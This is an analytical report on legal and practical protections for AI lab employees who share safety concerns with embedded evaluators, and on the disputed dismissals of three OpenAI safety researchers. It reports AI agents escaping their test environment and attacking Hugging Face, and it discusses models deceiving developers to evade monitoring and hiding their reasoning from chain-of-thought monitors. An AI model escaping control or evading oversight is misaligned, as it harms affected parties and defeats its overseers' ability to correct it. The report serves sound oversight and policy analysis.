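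The researcher could still be identified. Anthropic has to see a report to redact it, and a manager who reads about the gaps may remember who complained about them. The evaluators also use company hardware, so if one of them typed up the conversation there, the researcher's name would be stored on a machine her employer controls. Keeping the notes at METR would avoid this, but attackers might get them. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

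If the researcher is at OpenAI and isn't on Apollo's list, OpenAI learns that she wants to talk to an evaluator before she has explained the problem. OpenAI could approve the conversation and may have no bad intentions, but she can no longer report confidentially. The rule most deters cautious employees, who would want to sound out an evaluator before deciding how much to say.

If she is on the list, she can describe the gaps to Apollo, and they are relevant to its task. Apollo is testing four claims, including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt at subversion, and it has access to monitoring systems and the behavior they flagged. It might therefore confirm her account from the records and publish the finding without asking OpenAI to attest to anything she said. If the records don't settle the matter, Apollo has to ask OpenAI.

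OpenAI would then have fewer people to suspect than Anthropic. If only two of the five researchers who know about the gaps are on the approved list, a manager's chance of correctly guessing the source rises from one in five to one in two. If OpenAI has access to the record of formal conversations, it might not need to guess.

She would face different limits with the other evaluators. In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR looks for misbehavior that existing monitors missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Her concern would be relevant if it involved that run, but METR may have no arrangement for hearing it from her. Transluce is examining alignment evaluations, not live monitoring, and it cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee.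 If the researcher's main aim is to stop an unsafe release, a private report to directors who can halt it might achieve more than a redacted public report. It would protect her less, because the public would have no reason to watch how the company treated her.

### What an attestation rule does

There are good reasons not to let an evaluator publish whatever it hears. An employee may have misunderstood a system she doesn't work on, or know about a gap but not about the second monitor that covers it. She may also have a grudge. Once an evaluator publishes her claim, readers will trust it as they would the evaluator's own findings, and the company may be unable to rebut it without revealing secrets. If the company attests to a claim, readers have better reason to believe it, because the company has confirmed it despite having a reason to deny it. The rule also encourages evaluators to seek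 documents and logs, which are usually stronger evidence than a conversation.

But Apollo can't ask for an attestation without telling OpenAI what it has heard. The more exact the question, the more it reveals about the source. Asking whether a particular monitor was off on a particular weekend may identify the few people who were working then, while a general question about how the company monitors its training runs points to nobody. An evaluator could reduce the danger by asking about many facts at once, or by waiting until several people have mentioned the same thing. Finding the proof in the records is safer still, but OpenAI also decides which records Apollo may see.

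The rule also leaves the decision to the company, which has the most to lose and much less reason to confirm that its safeguards failed than that they worked. Apollo's right to announce a refusal partly makes up for this, but readers can learn from a refusal only if refusals are unusual. Declining to confirm that a monitor had worked would look bad if OpenAI confirmed nearly everything else, but would mean little if it often declined on grounds of confidentiality. Announcing that OpenAI refused to confirm something about its monitoring also reveals to everyone in the company that an employee had talked about it.

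According to Zvi, all three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed have criticised these terms. He quotes their argument that the structure makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also know from the inside how such negotiations go. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the talks were necessary after Altman's promise. Another, Tomek Korbak, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had objected to his contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". OpenAI disputes the researchers' account of the dismissals, but whichever side is right, colleagues who heard about them have a reason to avoid talking to evaluators without the company's approval.

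### Private interviews and the question of standards

METR proposed a different approach on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its agreement. According to Reuters, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. An employer might still find out who attended a private interview, but it wouldn't hear what they said. Employees would be best protected if evaluators chose whom to interview and spoke to many people, including some with nothing to report, because attendance would then reveal very little. An attestation rule would remove some of that protection as soon as the evaluator wanted to publish something it had heard.

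Private interviews also help the evaluators. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She criticised OpenAI for denying all four organisations access to its internal Slack, where they could have seen what staff say to one another. Reading Slack could also protect employees, since an evaluator who found a complaint there would not need its author to come forward. But it would expose people who never meant to report anything, and they might start to write more carefully.

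OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These arrangements are new, and a company that lets outsiders see unreleased models has good reason to start cautiously. An approved list limits how many people can accidentally reveal a trade secret. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why the list is necessary, since Anthropic had announced a month earlier that its staff could talk to METR without one. Some groundwork for standards also exists. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, and GovAI had published detailed recommendations in September.

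GovAI wants assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate problems. It lists monitoring of AI agents inside the company among the areas evaluators should cover first. Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks. If a researcher finds a gap the week after the evaluators leave, she can no longer tell them about it. She also can't count on them to follow up if the company promises a fix and doesn't deliver it.

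By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about the terms. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised and had narrowed the whole assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only initial. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae reports that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders have little basis to judge who is right.

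Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was "insufficient" for the claims Apollo has to check and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. If that happens, an employee who spoke to Apollo will have taken a risk for an inconclusive report.

### Evaluators who depend on an invitation

No law gives these evaluators a right to work inside the laboratories. The companies choose them, and experts told Reuters that this casts doubt on their independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially, but Clubic reports that it is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly for the first phase of the work. Anthropic would eventually like governments or a dedicated fund to pay. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only the computing costs, equipment and workspace.

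METR says it accepts no funding from the large laboratories, though it gets free access to their models. In August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it could probably survive without any one company's goodwill, but it could not do this kind of work without access. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also argue that METR is too close to Anthropic because both have roots in the AI safety movement.

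Evaluators depend on laboratories for access, which could make them reluctant to press an employee's complaint. Transluce hopes for a longer assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI, and METR's second assessment at OpenAI is also waiting for agreement on its scope. Either evaluator would have to weigh one unconfirmed complaint against months of future work. Chen gave some idea of the pressure when he replied to Meinke that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the talks were still open.

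METR's record suggests that a critical evaluator can keep its access. It published the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March, and Anthropic gave it far more access in October. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. It also published an account of new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring the same October, after OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. These cases involve technical tests the companies had agreed to. A dispute over what an employee said in confidence would strain the relationship more, and there is no public example of one yet.

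### Whether the agreements forbid retaliation

Neither company appears to have explicitly promised, as part of these agreements, not to retaliate against employees who talk to evaluators. Transluce's account of its terms with OpenAI covers access, pay, staff selection, disputes and publication, but not the treatment of employees. OpenAI's protocols have six headings, and none concerns retaliation. Neither Reuters nor Clubic mentions such a promise in its account of Anthropic's terms. The contracts or the companies' instructions to staff may contain one, but it can reassure employees only if they know about it.

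Anthropic's encouragement to share offers some practical protection, because the company would find it awkward to punish someone for doing what it had asked, at least if she avoided the excluded subjects. But an employee cannot easily prove that a poor performance review six months later was retaliation, and general encouragement gives her no procedure for complaining about it.

OpenAI's employees have less to rely on, because the company's Raising Concerns Policy counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee on the approved list may discuss confidential matters with Apollo, but one who is not on it could be breaking the rules by telling an evaluator the same thing. In October OpenAI stated that it does "not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach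 of trust'*. OpenAI made that statement while defending its dismissal of the three researchers, and it does not cover smaller penalties that are harder to detect. An employee penalised for talking to an evaluator would have to seek a legal remedy, and she may have none if the law does not recognise a private evaluator as someone she can report to.

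## Which reports the law protects, and who must receive them

None of the American whistleblower laws written for AI companies lists private evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell. The California and Illinois laws, and a bill before Congress, each name the offices and managers who can receive a protected report. An employee may therefore lose her protection if she tells METR, a private evaluator, what she could have told the state attorney general.

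### California's SB 53

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports that a developer has broken its requirements, but protects reports of a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule only if they come from a "covered employee". The enacted text in LegiScan's *CA SB53* defines covered employees as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths and injuries from a model its developer no longer controls. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

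LawAI finds the law's definition of who qualifies ambiguous. An engineer who runs a monitoring system almost certainly qualifies, but a colleague who trains the models and notices gaps in it might not, though she may understand them just as well. The law also covers only people whose employment contracts fall under California law.

To be protected under SB 53, a covered employee must report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The whistleblower chapter does not define "federal authority". CAISI has a good claim to be one because it is part of the US Department of Commerce, but METR, Apollo and the British government's institute do not. SB 53 therefore excludes private and foreign bodies, but it does not exclude a body just because it cannot impose sanctions.

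She also needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. She doesn't have to be right, but the danger must come from a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that harmed hundreds of teenagers in separate incidents would not meet this definition. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, one disappointed advocate said lawmakers had "winnowed down" the protections to certain staff and certain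 threats.

A covered employee at a large developer may use the anonymous internal channel if she believes in good faith that the danger exists, which is a looser standard than reasonable cause. The company must send her monthly updates that cover what it has done about her report. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any she has accused. But the ban on retaliation still depends on reasonable cause, so an employee whose belief is honest but poorly founded has a right to use the channel but may have no protection if the company identifies her.

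An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. A court can award her legal fees if she wins, and it can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. To get this order, she needs only to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order.

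From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the employee reports he has reviewed. This should produce the kind of figures that no major laboratory publishes about its own channel. However, he does not have to review every report, and he must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, which could be a great deal because there are so few large developers.

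Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General may share them with other parts of the state government or with federal agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. That list omits the risk to the employee, although the state's whistleblower hotline rules may keep her name confidential.

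California lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. Most incidents that meet the law's definition involve harm that has already happened, so an independent researcher who finds a dangerous weakness before anyone has exploited it would usually have no incident to report.

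### Illinois and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of California's wording. It keeps the definition of a covered employee, the required belief and the monthly updates, and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients. But it has no rules on burden of proof, legal fees or court orders, and it gives nobody a right to sue for violations.

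An employee would have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act instead. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, SB 315 amends that act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of violations of the new AI law. Since 2025 the Whistleblower Act has also covered good-faith reports to the government about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so it may protect a report about a danger that breaks no law.

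The Illinois law exempts employees' reports from public records requests, but the exemption refers to reports made under Section 30, which has nothing to do with reporting. The whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court may well treat this as a drafting error, but until one does, an employee considering a confidential report cannot be sure the exemption would cover it.

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor can only report what it finds, but unlike METR, it will have a legal right to see company documents. It is not on the list of recipients, so the law does not clearly protect an employee who tells the auditor where to look.

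New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on the same day as the Illinois law, appears to add no whistleblower protection. Employees there rely on Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is broader than SB 53 in some ways. It has no threshold of 50 victims, and it covers former employees and individual contractors. It protects people who tell a supervisor or a public body about a practice they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but a private evaluator is not a public body.

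### European law

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people based on their connection with an organisation, whatever their role, so employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and suppliers' staff can all qualify. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act itself, and this extension was due to apply from August 2026. Someone making a report must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can use the company's official channel or go straight to a national authority or an EU body such as the AI Office.

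The AI Office's online tool is therefore a recognised recipient as well as a secure inbox. If she writes anonymously and someone later identifies her, she keeps her protection. The AI Office cannot give her back her job, though. To get it back, she would have to bring a claim under a member state's law, which would be difficult for someone employed in San Francisco.

The directive covers breaches, not dangers in general, but breaches include technically lawful conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Gaps in monitoring might therefore be reportable in Europe even if they break no Californian rule.

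### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, is the closest thing to a national standard. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the House has a companion bill. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or an "AI violation", which includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone broke the law.

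The text published by U.S. Congress lists the outside recipients as the appropriate regulatory official, the Attorney General, regulatory and law enforcement agencies, and members and committees of Congress. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* adds that workers could report to their own boss, and that workers who faced retaliation could win back their jobs and receive twice their lost pay. According to PolicyRisk, companies could not make workers waive these rights or force them into private arbitration. SB 53 has no clause on arbitration.

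AIWI wants the bill changed so that courts can intervene as soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation, as they can in California. It also wants the bill to protect people who go public after other channels have failed, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

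### Whether Congress would displace the state laws

Another set of federal proposals could weaken the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call (2026) noted that the bill did not distinguish this from preemption, or overriding state law. DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), also thought the draft could preempt all three laws. Employees would still have had some protection, because the draft included its own whistleblower provisions, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI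 Goes Federal* describes.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the act's Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Whistleblower protection is not on that list, so California's rule on reporting catastrophic dangers might survive.

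California's rule on reporting violations would lose much of its use if Congress overrode the duty to follow a published safety framework. An employee whose company ignored its framework would then have no state violation to report. The state's general whistleblower law also covers violations of federal law, so she could still report a breach of any federal duty that replaced the state one.

Trahan has since been rewriting the bill, and her 19 November version would not override state laws that offer stronger protection. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which may favour her version. The White House has meanwhile directly opposed at least one state bill, Utah's HB 286, which would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It died in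 the state senate after the administration called it "unfixable".

### One conversation under each law

Suppose the researcher who found the gaps works on monitoring at a Californian laboratory, so she is a covered employee. She has good reason to think that a model could escape the company's control, but the company has broken no rule. She tells an embedded evaluator. The table shows whether the law would protect that report, and whether it would protect the same report made to someone else. "Probably" and "doubtful" mark readings of the law's wording, not court rulings.

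| Who she tells | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | Yes | If the company's reporting procedure allows it |
| California Attorney General | Yes | Probably, as a law enforcement agency | No |
| A member of Congress | Probably, as a federal authority | Yes | No |
| CAISI | Probably, as a federal authority | Doubtful, since it regulates nothing | No |
| EU AI Office | No | Doubtful | Yes, if the practice counts as a breach |
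| Embedded evaluator | No | No | Only if it runs the company's reporting channel |
| Journalist | No | No | Only in limited cases |

Illinois and New York treat the evaluator the same way California does. The EU column has an exception because the directive lets a company hire an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. A laboratory could therefore make an embedded evaluator an official recipient of reports from its European staff.

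The researcher can improve her position by also telling her manager or the Attorney General, especially if she does so before talking to the evaluator. If she goes to the evaluator first and the company dismisses her, it can say that it punished an unauthorised disclosure and would have done so whatever else she reported. SB 53 allows a company to defend itself by proving "legitimate, independent reasons", and her conversation with the evaluator could count as one. That defence would be weak at Anthropic, which encourages its staff to talk to METR, and stronger at OpenAI if she was not on the approved list. If she has already reported to the Attorney General, the company can still make that argument, but she has a protected report on file from before it had any complaint about her.

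The evaluator might offer to take the finding to the Attorney General for her. That could help address the hazard, but SB 53 protects an employee for disclosing information to the Attorney General, and a court would have to decide whether the evaluator's report counts as her disclosure.

Her employment status matters as much as who receives her report. The next table assumes that each person reports the same lawful but dangerous practice to a recipient the law recognises.

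| Law | Employee | Contractor | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Protected if her job involves managing these risks | Not protected | Not protected, but can report incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Protected if her job involves managing these risks | Not protected by this act | Not protected, but can report incidents |
| New York Labor Law | Protected | Protected if working as an individual | Not protected |
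| Federal bill (pending) | Protected if the company failed to respond to a specific danger | Same as an employee | Not protected |
| EU directive | Protected if the practice breaches the AI Act or defeats its purpose | Same as an employee | Not protected, and must give a name to complain |

These laws give outsiders little protection because most of them are employment laws. A company that cuts off an independent researcher's access to its models has not dismissed or demoted anyone. SB 53 does not protect the embedded evaluators themselves either, because they are not the company's employees. The EU directive might cover them because they have a working relationship with the company.

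Lawmakers have some reason to leave private evaluators off the list. A government office has public duties and legal rules on secrecy, while almost anyone could set up a nonprofit and call it an evaluator. If the law protected disclosures to all of them, a company could lose control of its trade secrets. But that argument is weak for an evaluator the company has let in under a contract that already restricts what the evaluator may disclose. Such an evaluator is the outsider best placed to check an employee's claims, yet she has the least protection when she talks to it. A law could protect conversations with evaluators that meet a standard of independence and security, or with the auditors that Illinois will soon require.

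### What a legal claim adds to a body without sanctions

If the company dismisses the researcher, she has to go to court for a remedy. Under SB 53, she must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. If she does, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Say a judge thinks it 60% likely that her report played some part, and 65% likely that the company would have dismissed her regardless, for missing deadlines. She would lose if she had to prove that the report made the difference, but she wins under SB 53 because 65% falls well short of clear and convincing evidence, which courts treat as a high probability. The EU directive is even more favorable to her, because once she shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify what it did.

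A reporting-only body can strengthen such a claim. Its records can show that she raised the problem before any bad performance review. If it confirms that the gaps were real, she can more easily show that she had reasonable cause for her belief.

An oversight body's promise of confidentiality can make it harder for an employee to prove retaliation. If the body has kept her name secret, the company can deny knowing that she reported anything, and she must prove that it guessed. If she reports openly, she gives up her best protection against retaliation but also removes the company's easiest defence.

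The remedies for an employee who faces retaliation depend on the law. The federal bill would provide reinstatement and double back pay. SB 53's whistleblower section lists court orders and legal fees but not reinstatement or damages, though it leaves other state remedies available. Even double back pay may not make up for her loss if most of it is unvested equity, and reinstatement would return her to the team she reported.

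Getting any of this takes time and money. A lawsuit can last years, while a training run may be over in months. A temporary order can protect her job during the case, but it will not stop the run. Under SB 53 she can recover her lawyers' fees only if she wins, so until then she has to pay them herself or find lawyers willing to risk not being paid.

Proving motive remains the hardest part of a retaliation claim, even with a favourable burden of proof. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. The paper argues that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees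 therefore learn to keep quiet. SB 53's easier test would probably not have helped her, because child-safety concerns rarely involve a single incident with more than 50 victims.

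## What happened to employees and outsiders who spoke up

Three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, lost their jobs at OpenAI in autumn 2026. Of the disputed dismissals at AI companies, theirs has the fullest public record. Both sides have published accounts, and much of the dispute is about how employees may deal with outside evaluators.

### From the Hugging Face attack to the dismissals

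In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI let the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examine its records of the attack. METR reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

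Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the inquiry. He told The Wall Street Journal that he had warned colleagues METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help read the agents' logs. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

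Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, with Wang as a co-author, on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In August 2026 Balesni helped write a proposal that AI companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Wang wanted the whole industry to slow down. She and 393 other OpenAI employees had signed the July petition for "pacing" AI development, a term she coined.

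On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of their Signal chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies. A week later, around 1 October, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Korbak wrote in a post, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

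Korbak, Wang and Balesni then wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory bodies, and published the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They didn't ask for their jobs back. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations, but its public replies came from its research leaders, not from the committee.

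### Where the two accounts differ

Both sides accept that the three worked with outside safety organisations, that a security investigation came before the dismissals, and that OpenAI knew about their safety concerns. OpenAI says it championed their voices. The two sides disagree about most of what the investigation found.

| Matter | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Their safety work and their contact with outsiders | Repeated violations of clear policies on sensitive information |
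| Confidential information | They never shared any outside the company and did not leak to The Information | They mishandled sensitive information, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator |
| Signal chats | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
| The executive's emails (Wang only) | She had asked IT to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |
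| State of the rules | The company was still writing its policies for the inquiry | The policies were clear |

OpenAI could settle part of the last disagreement by publishing the rules that applied in August. That would reveal nothing personal about the three researchers and probably nothing about its models. It would be harder to establish publicly what information the company thinks they mishandled, or who spoke to The Information. The letter also mentions a rumour inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo, which the researchers say nobody raised with them.

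Disappearing messages make it harder to settle whether an employee leaked a secret. She might have used them to hide a leak or to protect a colleague who spoke in confidence. Once the messages are gone, neither she nor the company can use them as evidence.

None of the three appears to have filed a lawsuit or a formal complaint by early December. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They requested answers by 13 November, but no reply from OpenAI has become public.

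The lawmakers could not insist on one because their party was in the minority. Democrats gain the power to subpoena witnesses and documents on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

A subpoena may not produce the file quickly either. In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The introduction to the state's complaint doesn't mention the dismissals.

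### Was the stated reason a pretext?

A pretext is a reason an employer gives to hide its real one. Balesni has called the dismissals pretextual, and in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* he says the company punished the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Employers rarely admit such a motive, so courts and investigators usually look for indirect signs, such as suspicious timing, changing reasons, a lack of written grounds, and harsher treatment than other employees received for the same conduct.

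OpenAI dismissed the three about five weeks after METR's report and less than three weeks after Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Balesni later recalled that auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over that access in his last week there. This fits the researchers' account, but the dismissals also came a week after the phone checks, as one would expect if the investigation had found a real violation.

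Korbak's earlier history at OpenAI somewhat favours the company. Korbak says he had been raising concerns about monitoring for months, and during that time OpenAI made him its contact for METR. In a public post quoted by thezvi, he had also written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. OpenAI did not dismiss him then, which suggests that criticism alone was not enough to end his career there. The leak investigation may still have given managers a reason to dismiss people they already wanted gone.

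OpenAI has consistently said that the three researchers broke rules on sensitive information, but the details have changed. Its first statement, which appears in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, referred to policies on "accessing and handling" such information. Its 9 October statement mentioned only handling, and also alleged a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. A spokeswoman later said that Wang's access to the executive's email had not itself been a problem, although Wang says she was told it was the reason for her dismissal.

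These statements can all be true. For example, OpenAI might object to something Wang did with the emails rather than to her access. But each new statement has made the misconduct sound broader without identifying it, so outsiders have no specific claim to check. On 9 October, the company promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Wang says she opened one email and reported it, so either OpenAI did not forgive such a mistake or her account leaves out something important.

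The researchers say OpenAI gave them its reasons only orally. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details of what he had said or when. Balesni was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups. He publicly invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing and predicted that it would not.

OpenAI's silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company says it generally keeps employment matters private, and lawyers often advise employers to say little when a lawsuit is possible. An earlier case may also have made OpenAI more cautious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher the company dismissed in 2024, says it told him exactly which action he was fired for, and Thezvi points out that this made OpenAI look worse.

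There is little public information about how comparable staff were treated. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed the pacing petition. He has publicly worried that models are becoming harder to monitor. Hundreds of other employees signed and apparently kept their jobs, so signing alone was probably not enough to get someone dismissed. But a chief scientist's position is very different from a researcher's, and most signatories did not spend the summer talking to METR.

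It would be useful to compare these three with people who broke the same rules without criticising the company. The security team also questioned other people. The researchers' claim would be much stronger if some of those people had also used Signal with outsiders and received a warning, and weaker if OpenAI had also dismissed a salesman for the same thing. Only someone with the investigation file and the company's disciplinary records could make this comparison.

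Public evidence shows that OpenAI dismissed three people who had pushed for more outside scrutiny and has not given specific reasons, but it doesn't establish that they were dismissed for their advocacy. Even if Korbak proved his version of events, he might not win a case, because California's SB 53 does not list METR among the people an employee may safely tell. He would probably have a stronger case if he relied on the concerns he had raised inside the company.

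### Earlier cases at OpenAI, and a lawsuit against xAI

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Two months later, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said he had shared the memo with board members after a security incident and had then received a formal warning. He said the alleged leak was a document of safety ideas that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

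In both this case and the 2026 one, a safety researcher had gone to the board or its members, and OpenAI investigated a leak and objected to what he had shared with outsiders. Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee whom thezvi quotes, sees a habit of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. A pattern like this makes retaliation more plausible, but safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they would be overrepresented among those accused of leaking even at a company that treated everyone alike.

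OpenAI's exit agreements affected far more people. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. If that is right, the agreements show how a company can keep people quiet without retaliating against anyone, because an employee who reads the clause may decide not to speak.

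On 4 June 2024, current and former employees used the "Right to Warn" letter to ask AI companies to let staff raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation (The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024)). They also asked for an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. That organisation would have been a reporting-only body unless a government gave it powers. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, later wrote to Altman and cited press coverage of the insiders' warning.

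In July some OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can impose sanctions, to investigate whether the company's non-disclosure agreements were too restrictive (Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024). OpenAI said its policies protected employees' rights to make lawful disclosures. Senators then sent the company their own questions, but the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said this was not enough to undo the chilling effect (Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*). By then, publicity had at least led OpenAI to drop its threat to employees' equity.

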